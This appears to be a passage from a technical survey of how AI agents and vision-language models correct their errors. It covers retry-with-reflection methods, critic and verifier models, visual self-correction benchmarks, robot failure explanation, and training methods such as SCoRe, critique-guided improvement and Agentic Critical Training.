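If nobody corrects the agent during the task, it can start over with a record of what went wrong. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes this as reinforcement learning in words, with no change to the model's parameters. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator judges the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory and the verdict and writes down what the actor should do differently. A memory holds the last one to three notes, which the actor reads before its next attempt.

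In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the environment reports when a task is complete. Otherwise, a rule ended the attempt if the agent had used more than 30 actions, or had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times. The system then restored the household to its initial state. With up to 12 attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. Its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that wrote no notes, which stopped improving after six or seven attempts. Both agents could start over the same number of times, so extra attempts do not explain the difference.

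In ALFWorld, the agent commonly failed by acting as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. It then took many useless actions and couldn't find the original mistake. A note about the missing object could prevent this on the next attempt.

Reflexion gained 20 points on 100 HotPotQA questions, but its evaluator compared each answer with the known correct one, the kind of help that Huang and colleagues criticised. Written reflection still helped in a control experiment, adding 8 points to the smaller gain the agent made from reading only its previous trajectory. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, where the model wrote its own tests, Shinn and colleagues report 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

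Websites don't normally report that a user's task is complete, so Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a model as the evaluator in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*. Their opening example of a task is finding the cost of the latest cancelled order. The evaluator received the instruction, the list of actions and the last screenshot. In one version, GPT-4V judged the screenshot directly. In others, a smaller model described the screenshot and a language model judged the description.

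These evaluators agreed with WebArena's hand-written rules on 74.4% to 82.1% of the tasks. The agent succeeded on only 15.6% of the tasks, so an evaluator that called every attempt a failure would have agreed with the rules about 84% of the time, more often than any of these evaluators did. Lù and colleagues later found that the rules miss many real successes, which also makes them a doubtful standard.

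Even so, the evaluators were useful for retries. With up to three rounds of Reflexion, the weakest evaluator raised the agent's success rate from 15.6% to roughly 18%, a relative gain of 16%, and GPT-4V raised it to roughly 20%, a relative gain of 29%. The agent received only the verdict, not the evaluator's written explanation, which might have helped further.

### When a false alarm costs more than a miss

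Pan and colleagues noticed that rejecting a successful attempt did more damage than accepting a failed one. When the evaluator accepted a failure, the agent lost the chance to retry, but the result was no worse than before. When it rejected a success, the agent had to repeat a task it had already completed, and nearly always failed. They describe the finding as preliminary and give no figures. Reflection probably contributes to these failures, because the agent has to invent a reason why the right approach was wrong.

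A short calculation shows when the asymmetry matters. Let s be the chance that a retry succeeds after a success, and q the chance that it succeeds after a failure. A false alarm then costs 1 − s of a success on average, and a miss costs q. If an attempt is wrong with probability w, a retry is worthwhile only if w·q > (1 − w)·(1 − s), or

w > (1 − s)/(1 − s + q).

Suppose a retry succeeds 10% of the time, whether the first attempt succeeded or failed. Rejecting a successful attempt then loses 0.9 of a success on average, while accepting a failed one loses only 0.1, so the evaluator should reject an attempt only if it is at least 90% certain that the attempt failed. If retries after a success succeeded 90% of the time, and retries after a failure still succeeded 10% of the time, the threshold would be 50%.

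The total damage also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Take an evaluator that wrongly rejects 10% of successes and wrongly accepts 10% of failures, with s and q still at 10%. For 100 tasks, the losses are:

| Agent's success rate | Lost through false alarms | Lost through misses |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.4 tasks | 0.8 tasks |
| 60% | 5.4 tasks | 0.4 tasks |

For the weak agent of 2024, failures were so common that misses lowered the success rate more than half as much as false alarms did. For a stronger agent, false alarms cause most of the loss. Current judges err mostly by accepting failures, which is the less harmful error for a stronger agent's success rate. But a benchmark scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, while a user who trusts the wrong amount of $2,126.32 may be worse off than one who gets no answer.

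The asymmetry can also shrink or reverse at other moments. For example, even a small suspicion justifies an objection before an agent cancels an order. On coding tasks, HiSentinel could intervene often without much harm. But LivePlan's comparison suggests that false alarms can do harm there too, since the periodic adviser caused almost half as many failures as it prevented.

If a task only asks for information, the system can avoid much of the loss from a false rejection by saving the first answer. For example, if a critic wrongly rejects a web agent's answer of $365.42, the agent can produce a second answer and a judge can choose between the two. This doesn't work if the first attempt changed something on the site, because the site has only one current state.

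### Undo, reset or a message

The three kinds of correction ask very different things of the environment:

| Correction | What the environment must allow | If the agent opened the wrong order | If the agent cancelled the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo one step | return to the exact previous state | go back to the order list | usually impossible |
| Send advice | nothing beyond the agent's normal actions | "this order is from October 2022" | the agent can only try to repair the damage |
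| Retry the task | return to the initial state | start again with a note about the dates | only possible on a copy of the shop |

Detecting an error after a step requires only screenshots, so VisCritic could monitor an agent on a live shopping site. Recovering from the error, however, requires a way to undo the step. If going back leaves the data on the server changed, a judge that uses only screenshots may miss it.

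A full retry usually requires resetting the environment. ALFWorld and WebArena allow this, but live services normally don't, so a second attempt to order a coffee may leave the user with two. AdaPRA's agent doesn't need a reset because it can build on the files from earlier attempts. It can still train a new model when old models and notes are present, and each attempt produces a separate submission.

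Advice can work in any environment where the system can add text to the agent's prompt, which is probably why Meta could deploy Wink for thousands of developers. But advice helps only if the agent follows it. In nearly all the cases where the agent succeeded without LivePlan but failed with it, the researchers found that the advice was correct and the agent didn't follow it. In one case, the adviser named all five places that needed changes. The agent edited one place correctly, later undid another correct edit because it had decided the edit was wrong, and submitted an incomplete fix.

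## Correcting errors of perception

An agent that works from screenshots or camera images can misread them. Suppose the web agent receives the order page as an image and misreads the total of $365.42 as $385.42. If it checks its answer by rereading its own notes, it finds the right order, the right status and a plausible amount, and confirms the mistake. A language model receives page text as tokens, short chunks of text that preserve every digit. An image first passes through a vision encoder, a network that turns patches of the image into numerical features. If the encoder has lost the difference between a 6 and an 8, more reasoning can't restore it. The agent needs to look at the image again or get the same information from another source.

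### What current models misread

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy. The models had no tools, and 58% of the questions came with an image. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases.

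The 73% is less striking than it sounds, because most of the questions were image questions to begin with. It implies that image questions produced wrong answers about twice as often as text questions, or somewhat more. The researchers also kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so the share doesn't describe everyday use.

Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each question and measured how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, this score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks (from 97.5% to 55.1%) but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks (from 69.9% to 66.8%). A model can catch procedural mistakes by reasoning for longer, but if it has misread an image, it mostly continues to reason from the misreading.

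Trying again helps with only some of these errors. About half of the lost score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Using a second model as a critic may not help, even if it comes from a different company, because models often misread the same image. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors.

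Other recent tests also suggest that many errors come from perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about things the image doesn't show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short questions, found models consistently weak at visual tasks that people do easily.

### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

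In *VOLCANO*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) trained a single model to answer a question about an image, criticise its answer, revise it, and decide which version is better. The loop runs up to three times and stops early if the model prefers the older version. GPT-3.5 wrote the critiques for the training data, working from captions and lists of objects because it couldn't view images.

On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions that tests for hallucination (describing things that aren't in the image), revision helped only with the decision step. The model hallucinated in 52% of its first answers. The rate rose to 56% when it accepted every revision and fell to 49% with the decision step, but each change from the first answers amounts to only three or four questions. On POPE, which has 9,000 questions about whether an object is present, Volcano scored 88.2%, compared with 86.1% for the model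 it was built on, but the extra training may account for some of that gain.

Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, separated the source of feedback from its use. A model had to name the object in a given region of a crowded scene, choosing in effect among 150 labels. The researchers then compared three kinds of feedback:

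- In intrinsic self-correction, they told the model to "Carefully review and refine your answer", with the image still in the prompt.
- In self-verification, the same model received a cropped or marked view of the object and answered yes or no to whether the label fitted. If it answered no, it tried again.
- An oracle told the model whether the label was right, but not what the right label was.

The table shows the percentage of correct labels on 100 images, after three to five rounds.

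| Model | First answer | Intrinsic | Self-verification | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35.9 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| ViP-LLaVA | 35.9 | 25.7 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| CogVLM | 16.0 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4V | 40.4 | 23.0 | 42.4 | 53.3 |

Ruling out one of 150 labels narrows the choice much less than ruling out one of five options did on CommonSenseQA, so the models must have been able to find a better label once they knew the first was wrong. Some labels are close in meaning, such as "grass" and "field", which makes a second guess easier than it would be with 150 unrelated labels.

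Self-verification changed both the question put to the model and its view of the image, and both changes seem to have helped. LLaVA-1.5's F1 score for judging its own labels was 51.1 with intrinsic self-correction. It rose to 56.2 when the model answered a yes-or-no question about the whole image with the object marked, and to 61.7 when it saw only the cropped object. Self-verification still achieved only about a quarter of the oracle's gain for LLaVA-1.5.

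In *Self-Correction is More than Refinement*, He, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that prompting models to review their answers rarely improved accuracy. They tested four review prompts, three of which referred to the image, for instance by asking whether the model had missed any details. Across three models and six sets of multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose in only 2 of the 72 combinations of prompt, model and question set. With the prompt about details, MiniCPM's accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 61.7% to 48.5%, and to 42.6% after two more rounds.

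Some of the apparent successes were guesses. One model was asked about a teapot that wasn't visible in the picture. After review, it suggested that the teapot might be behind the woman, and concluded that there was one. In another case, a model corrected the number of chairs but got their colours wrong.

He and colleagues therefore used the corrections as training data instead. Whenever a review had changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse, they trained the model to prefer the right answer. Their method, Self-Correction Learning, raised the accuracy of MiniCPM's first answers on RealWorldQA from 61.7% to 63.5%. The trained model answers users' questions without revising its answers.

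### Finding the error and fixing it

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *VISCO*, scored critique and correction separately. Annotators labelled each reasoning step in 1,645 answers from vision-language models and explained every error. The tested model had to judge the final answer, judge each step and explain what was wrong. Its critique score is the geometric mean of three F1 scores:

(F1 for answers × F1 for steps × F1 for explanations)^(1/3).

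A model that guesses the verdicts but can't explain them gets a low score. For correction, the benchmark reports the recovery rate minus the disruption rate.

GPT-4o had a correction gain of 76.2 points with critiques written by people and 28.8 with its own. For the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, the gains were 33.4 and −10.2. The human critiques are close to an oracle, because the annotators had access to the right answers, but the difference shows that these models were much better at using accurate critiques than at producing them.

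A positive gain doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because the benchmark contains 1,143 right answers and only 502 wrong ones. A model with a gain of 28.8 points would lower overall accuracy if it made more than about 23% of the right answers wrong.

GPT-4o's critiques scored 46.8 on perception tasks and 55.7 on reasoning tasks. People did better on perception, scoring 88.5 compared with 84.6 on reasoning. When the researchers examined 100 failed critiques by hand, they found that misperception had at least partly caused 60% of the failures on reasoning tasks. The models also tended to approve answers too readily, and all of them judged fewer answers incorrect than the annotators did.

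Wu and colleagues then made the critic return to the image. Their method, LookBack, works in three steps:

1. The model breaks each reasoning step into single claims and turns them into questions. "The toilet is directly behind the cat" becomes "Is the toilet directly behind the cat?"
2. It answers each question from the image.
3. It compares these answers with the original reasoning and writes the critique.

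LookBack resembles Chain-of-Verification for text, which also replaces a general review with narrow questions. It raised GPT-4o's critique score on perception tasks from 46.8 to 54.2 and its correction gain from 28.8 to 34.9, which is still less than half the gain with human critiques. A narrow question directs the model to the right detail, but the same vision encoder processes that detail.

### Separate visual critics

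Another approach is to train a second model to find visual errors. *Critic-V* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) pairs a "reasoner", which answers the question, with a critic, which examines the image and the answer and writes feedback in words. The reasoner then revises. To create training data, a language model inserted false details into correct answers, much as contractors had inserted bugs to train CriticGPT. Several models wrote critiques of the altered answers, and the researchers ranked these partly by the Jaccard index,

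J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A is the set of inserted errors and B the set of errors the critic reported. If there are three inserted errors and the critic reports four, two of them real, then J = 2/5. The index therefore penalises both missed and invented errors. The critic learned to prefer the higher-ranked critiques through direct preference optimisation.

The system outperformed GPT-4V on five of eight benchmarks, but this is weak evidence of the critic's effect because the underlying models also differ. VISCO provides some independent evidence that this kind of training helps. At 72 billion parameters, LLaVA-Critic, a version of LLaVA-OneVision trained to evaluate answers, had a correction gain of 15.4 points when using its own critiques. This was the highest gain of any open model tested, compared with −10.2 for LLaVA-OneVision itself.

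*ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2026) also uses a second model, but does not describe the error to the first. The second model, a verifier, checks the first model's answer. If the check casts doubt on the answer, the system adds an emotional message to the prompt, usually one expressing discouragement, and the first model answers again. The verifier then chooses between the two answers.

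The paper justifies using a separate verifier by claiming that intrinsic self-correction has a "fundamental ceiling". It supports this claim mostly with earlier work, which found that models can correct errors presented to them but not the same errors in their own output. Its own evidence is one experiment, which tested safety rather than perception. LLaVA-1.5 complied with 71.6% of harmful requests accompanied by an image. With the emotional messages, the rate fell to 50.3% when LLaVA-1.5 was its own verifier and to 40.1% when the verifier was Gemma3-12B.

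This result shows that LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, was a worse judge of itself than a newer model was, but it doesn't establish a general limit. In a related test, newer verifiers with 3 to 4 billion parameters came within about three points of Gemma3-12B, so size isn't the whole explanation, though these verifiers may be better judges than LLaVA-1.5.

ESC's results on perception are mixed. MMVP consists of 150 pairs of similar images, and a model must answer correctly for both images in a pair to get credit. ESC raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 18.7% to 26.0%, or 11 more pairs, and Qwen2-VL's from 41.3% to 45.3%, or six more. On RealWorldQA, LLaVA-1.5 gained only two questions out of 765. Qwen2-VL gained 30 points on POPE, but its baseline was close to 50% because it almost always answered "no". Correcting that bias is useful but provides little evidence of better vision.

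### Returning an image instead of words

A written critique has to describe a visual error in a form the agent can use, such as "the point is too far left". *Visually grounded self-reflection* avoids this step by showing the model where its answer landed. In *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026) had models find items in pictures of tables and charts, for example by giving the pixel coordinates of a particular number in a table. After each guess, the system marks the location with a red dot and returns a small crop centred on it. The model can then guess again or submit its answer. An answer counts as correct if it is within 40 pixels of the target or, on a bar chart, inside the target bar.

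The feedback doesn't indicate whether the dot is in the right place. If the dot is on the number next to the correct one, the model has to detect the error and work out its direction. HiViG, the critic for computer-use agents, marks the location of a proposed click in the same way, but the critic, rather than the agent, interprets the mark.

Untrained models made little use of the crops. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL repeated its earlier guess in up to 77% of runs, depending on the task. The table shows average accuracy on four kinds of task that differed from the training examples, such as larger tables and bar charts.

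| Training and feedback | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one guess | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| Untrained, with marked crops | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, one guess | 30.1% | 70.2% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, with marked crops | 40.0% | 73.2% |
| VRRL, with marked crops | 45.7% | 78.4% |

VRRL, the paper's training method, concentrates on recovery from earlier mistakes. Most of the improvement comes from learning to locate things at all, and the crops added only three points for the larger model under standard training. A variant of the 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to stop after its first guess still averaged 42.6%. Practice at correcting errors seems to improve the first guess as well.

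Revision mattered more in a maze task, where the system drew the model's proposed path on the map as a red line. On mazes larger than those in training, VRRL raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model to 52.2%, compared with 36.0% for standard reinforcement learning. Revisions accounted for 23 percentage points of VRRL's accuracy, while the model with standard training had stopped revising.

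Tang and colleagues point out that their method needs an environment that can draw the answer on the image. This suits computer-use agents, since every click has coordinates. It wouldn't directly help a model count the chairs in a photo, although the model could be made to point to each one. A dot on the order total also wouldn't necessarily reveal that the model had read a 6 as an 8, but a closer crop of the amount might.

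### Steering a description phrase by phrase

All these methods work on complete answers. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while the model is still writing. The researchers first examined 500 image descriptions by LLaVA-1.5 and found that hallucinations were most frequent at the start of each phrase, where the model chooses what to mention next. Later words in the phrase have more context to constrain them.

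Their method uses a small reward model based on CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space of features. The reward for a phrase is the cosine similarity between its features and those of the image. To train the reward model, the researchers provoked hallucinations with noisy images and misleading prompts, then had the vision-language model judge its own phrases against the clean image. In use, the method, PSRD, works as follows:

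1. At the start of a phrase, the system tries several of the most probable first words and scores the resulting phrases.
2. If the best score R is above a threshold τ, it keeps that phrase.
3. Otherwise, it repeats the phrase with a small penalty δ, meant to steer the model away from unsupported words, and estimates how quickly the score responds: m = (R(δ) − R(0))/δ.
4. It then tries a penalty of α = δ + η·(τ − R(δ))/m, where η is at least 1. If this fails, it keeps the best phrase it has found.

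Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the best phrase scores 0.20 without a penalty and 0.22 with a penalty of 0.1. Then the slope m is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 and, with η = 1, the next penalty is 0.1 + (0.30 − 0.22)/0.2 = 0.5. The system keeps a fallback because the score may not change linearly with the penalty.

On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell from 7.8% to 3.9%. The share of objects in the image that the descriptions covered also fell, from 51.0% to 48.2%. This small drop in coverage is unlikely to explain why the hallucination rate halved, although a model can reduce hallucinations by mentioning fewer objects.

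Comparisons with other methods are less certain. PSRD and Volcano both ended with a hallucination rate of 49% on MMHal-Bench, but Zhang and colleagues report a starting rate of 76% for LLaVA-1.5, while Lee and colleagues report 55% for its 7-billion-parameter version. PSRD's larger improvement may therefore come from a difference in test set-up.

### Robots

A robot usually can't undo the physical results of its perceptual errors. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) explains failures after they happen. It converts camera images, sound and the robot's own state into a written record at three levels: what the sensors detected, what happened at key moments, and what the scene looked like after each subgoal. A language model checks the subgoals in order. If one was not achieved, the model searches the more detailed record for the cause. If all were achieved but the task failed, it attributes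 the failure to the plan. A planner then uses the explanation to write a new sequence of actions.

If a robot drops a cup on the way to the sink, the sound shows when it fell, even if the camera missed it. The new plan can then begin by picking up the cup. But the language model reads only the written record, so if the vision system has labelled a bowl as a cup, the model's explanation will repeat the error.

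RoboMonkey (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) evaluates single movements before a robot makes them. It builds on a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a motor action. The system samples a few actions, fits a normal distribution to them to generate more candidates with little computation, and decides by majority vote whether the gripper should open or close. A verifier scores the candidates against the image and the instruction, and the robot carries out the best one. The verifier was trained on pairs of sampled actions, in which the better action was the one closer to a recorded demonstration. RoboMonkey raised success rates by 25 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks and by 9 on familiar ones.

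A successor, *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning for Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026), also rewords the instruction in several ways and samples actions for each version. This gives the verifier more varied candidates to choose from.

These systems differ in whether they revise an answer or only select one:

| System | Second look | Result |
|---|---|---|
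| Volcano | the same model criticises its answer | revises, then selects the old or new answer |
| LookBack | the same model answers narrow questions about the image | revises |
| Critic-V | a second model criticises the answer | revises |
| ESC | a second model checks the answer | revises, then selects the old or new answer |
| VRRL | the same model sees its guess marked on a crop | revises |
| PSRD | a reward model compares each phrase with the image | selects among possible phrases |
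| REFLECT | a language model reads a record of the sensor data | revises the plan |
| RoboMonkey | a verifier scores possible movements | selects |

Selecting among sampled movements suits motor control because a robot has to act several times a second, and corrections such as moving a gripper four millimetres to the left are hard to put into words. Selection works well when the samples vary around the right movement. But if the robot has mistaken the bowl for the cup, nearly all the samples will reach for the bowl, and the verifier can only choose among ways to pick up the wrong object.

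## Training models to revise

Most of the agents described so far had not been trained to use the feedback they received. One remedy is to fine-tune a model on transcripts in which a model makes a mistake and then corrects it. This works less well than one might expect, and the reasons shaped most of the later methods.

### Why imitating corrections disappoints

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested training by imitation before proposing an alternative in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered competition problems from MATH twice, the second time after an instruction beginning "There might be an error in the solution above". The researchers built training data from these attempts in two ways. STaR keeps the transcripts in which the first answer was wrong and the second was right. Pairing joins a wrong answer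 to a right one for the same problem, as Welleck and colleagues did in 2022 for their separate corrector. A second version of each dataset added examples in which both answers were right. The figures are percentages of 500 test problems.

| Training data | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
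| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pairs with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every STaR example began with a wrong answer, so the model never learned when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which both the first and second answers were right taught it this, but halved the number of wrong answers it corrected. With the extended set of pairs, no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The fine-tuned models often made no edits in their second attempt, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse.

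The other failure is that the model learns to correct mistakes other than its own. As training on pairs went on, it got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own first answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro had the same problem with programs. After training on pairs, it repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3% before training. But when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, its second attempts scored 1.8 points lower than its first.

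Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. When training simply rewarded a correct second answer, both answers improved and the gap between them stayed the same. On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by learning to correct itself or by learning to give the best possible first answer and then repeating it.

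### SCoRe

SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, makes repetition less attractive. In its first stage, training maximises the average of

r(y₂) − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)),

where r(y₂) is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise. The KL term penalises the model, π, for giving first answers that differ from those of the original model, π₀. The first answers therefore stay about as good or bad as before, and the model can only earn more by improving on them.

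The second stage rewards both answers. The first answer earns r(y₁), and the second earns

r(y₂) + α·(r(y₂) − r(y₁)), with α = 10.

A correction thus earns 11, a right answer left alone earns 1, a wrong answer left wrong earns 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −10. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right at first. If it repeats every answer, its second answers earn a total reward of 60. If it corrects six wrong answers and spoils one right answer, the total is 59 + 66 − 10 = 115. Without the bonus, the totals would be 60 and 65, and the incentive to risk a change would be much weaker.

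In one example, the model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. On its first attempt, it calculated 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, which gave 24 and the correct remainder of 3.

| Test | Model | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
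|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval | before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

Kumar and colleagues report gains in self-correction of 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval. These figures are changes in the accuracy difference between the first and second answers, which on MATH went from −11.2 to +4.4 points after training. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The starting point was also unusually poor, since the same untrained model lost only 1.0 point with *Self-Refine*. On HumanEval, most of the gain came from correcting more wrong answers.

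A user who sees only the final answer would compare SCoRe's final answers with the original model's first answers, and on MATH SCoRe's were 11.8 points better. Better first answers account for 7.4 of those points and revision for 4.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers produced even better first answers (61.8% correct), so learning to revise added 2.6 points, or 13 problems, and required writing two solutions. On HumanEval, SCoRe's first answers were slightly worse than the original model's, and the whole gain came from revision.

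SCoRe also did better than independent sampling when both produced the same number of solutions, a comparison most studies of self-correction lack. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 solutions, each revised once, raised it by 10.5 points.

The model had been trained to revise an answer only once. When it was given further rounds, its accuracy rose only slightly after the second answer and then levelled off. If it had kept correcting 14.5% of its wrong answers and changing 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones in each round, accuracy would eventually have reached about 86%.

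### One model that judges and revises

SCoRe has no step for an explicit verdict, so the model has to decide whether to change its answer while writing a new one. Two methods from 2025, self-rewarding correction and PAG, separate judging from revising. In both, one model writes a solution, judges it, and revises only if the verdict is "wrong".

Self-rewarding correction samples many solutions, verdicts on whether they are correct, and revisions, then combines compatible ones into complete transcripts. It fine-tunes the model on these transcripts before starting reinforcement learning. PAG ("policy as generative verifier") has the model alternate between solving problems and verifying its solutions during reinforcement learning, and rewards both correct answers and accurate verdicts.

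An explicit verdict protects the right answers that the model recognises, because the model leaves them unchanged. It also gives the model more to learn from, because a program can check the verdict on every answer during training, whereas SCoRe's bonus is zero unless a revision makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The verdict is still intrinsic, because the model reaches it without outside evidence.

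Learning to judge answers can improve a model's own answers, even if it never revises them. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 comparisons to train a vision-language model to pick the better of two responses. The developers discarded GPT's explanations for these comparisons so that the model would have to work out its own. The model became better at answering questions as well as at judging answers.

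### An agent that learns to use its critic

For agents, the critic is often a separate model. Developers can train it on whether its advice leads to a correct revision, as CTRL does, and Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, also train critics by reinforcement learning. But an agent may still fail to use good advice. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, therefore train both sides. Their method, critique-guided improvement or CGI, works as follows:

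1. At each step, the agent proposes five actions.
2. The critic assesses each one for its contribution to the task, its feasibility and its efficiency. It gives a grade from "Excellent" to "Very Poor" and suggests a revision.
3. The agent reads the critiques and writes the action that it will carry out.

To train the critic, the researchers gave GPT-4 an expert's solution to each task and had it write critiques. They kept only the critiques from successful runs and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write similar ones without the expert's solution. They then ran the agent with this critic and fine-tuned the agent on its successful runs and on the individual pairs of critique and revised action. They repeated this three times, restarting from the original model each time to limit overfitting.

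The tests used WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million real products; ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments; and TextCraft, in which agents craft items from the game Minecraft. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Agent, based on Llama 3 8B | No critic | Critiques its own actions | GPT-4o as critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.7 | 10.2 | 32.3 | 61.4 |
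| Fine-tuned on expert runs | 51.7 | 34.1 | 54.0 | 62.2 |
| Three rounds of CGI | not reported | not reported | not reported | 74.2 |

The trained critic greatly improved the untrained agent's score but raised the fine-tuned agent's by only 10.5 points. On WebShop, it slightly lowered the fine-tuned agent's score, from 76.1 to 74.7. Agents seem to become less responsive to advice after learning to copy experts. Practice with critiques countered this. When Yang and colleagues left the pairs of critiques and revised actions out of the first round of training, the average score fell from 68.5 to 50.4.

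Repeated fine-tuning on the agent's own successful runs, without a critic, reached 58.2, which is 16 points below CGI. CGI's advantage came entirely from ScienceWorld and TextCraft, since it scored slightly lower on WebShop (76.2 versus 78.2). The ScienceWorld result needs some caution because 350 of the training tasks came from that benchmark's test set, and some may resemble the evaluation tasks. The trained agent also still reads five critiques before every action, so the scores don't show how well it would perform without the critic.

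### Learning to compare actions

*Agentic Critical Training* (ACT; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses judgement only during training. It starts from recordings of experts. At each step of a recording, the untrained agent proposes an action. If it differs from the expert's, the agent receives the two actions in random order and has to say which is better. On the page with the cancelled orders, the choice might be between the link for #000000170, which the expert clicked, and the link for #000000177.

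The agent reasons before choosing, but its reward depends almost entirely on the choice, so nobody has to write example explanations. It earns 1 for the expert's action, 0.1 for another permitted action, and −0.5 if it doesn't mark its choice in the required format. After this stage, the agent learns to imitate the expert's actions, and may then continue with reinforcement learning on whole tasks. When deployed, it acts without being given candidates to compare.

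The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs. The first three columns are success rates and the last is a score out of 100.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.7% | 79.9% | 28.0% | 21.9 |
| Imitation for twice as long | 84.8% | 79.1% | 31.4% | 22.0 |
| ACT, then imitation | 89.8% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 32.9 |
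| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 90.8% | 39.5% | 30.5 |
| The same, with ACT first | 96.2% | 91.5% | 42.8% | 34.6 |
| The same, with DPO on ACT's pairs first | 93.6% | 90.1% | 41.4% | 33.6 |

The second row is a control with longer imitation training, which gave almost the same benefit as ACT on WebShop but none on ScienceWorld. The last row replaces ACT's reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same pairs. DPO achieved more than half of ACT's gain on WebShop and ScienceWorld but brought no gain on ALFWorld, so much of the benefit on the first two comes from the comparisons themselves.

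Liu and colleagues also tested whether a bad argument could mislead the trained judge. They inserted a plausible but wrong rationale into the model's own reasoning, favoring the worse action in each of 400 new pairs from ALFWorld. The original model then chose correctly in 2.25% of cases, compared with 50.75% for the trained model. Such resistance would help an agent that works with an unreliable critic, although they did not test this.

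ACT's comparisons all come from situations the expert reached. The agent learns to avoid mistakes but gets no practice recovering from them, at least until the final stage of reinforcement learning. In one ALFWorld trace, the fully trained agent worked out why an action had failed and changed course, while an agent trained only by imitation repeated the failed action to the end. This is only one pair of traces, so it's unclear how common this is.

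### An agent that rewards itself

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, have the agent judge its progress continually. Before every action, it writes a one-line reason and labels its latest step positive, neutral or negative. It reads this assessment before choosing the next action. During training, the labels also become rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1, so a whole run earns

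R = R_env + λ·Σₜ rₜ,

where R_env is normally 1 for success and 0 for failure, rₜ is the reward from the label at step t, and λ sets how much the labels count. The method is called Self-Guide.

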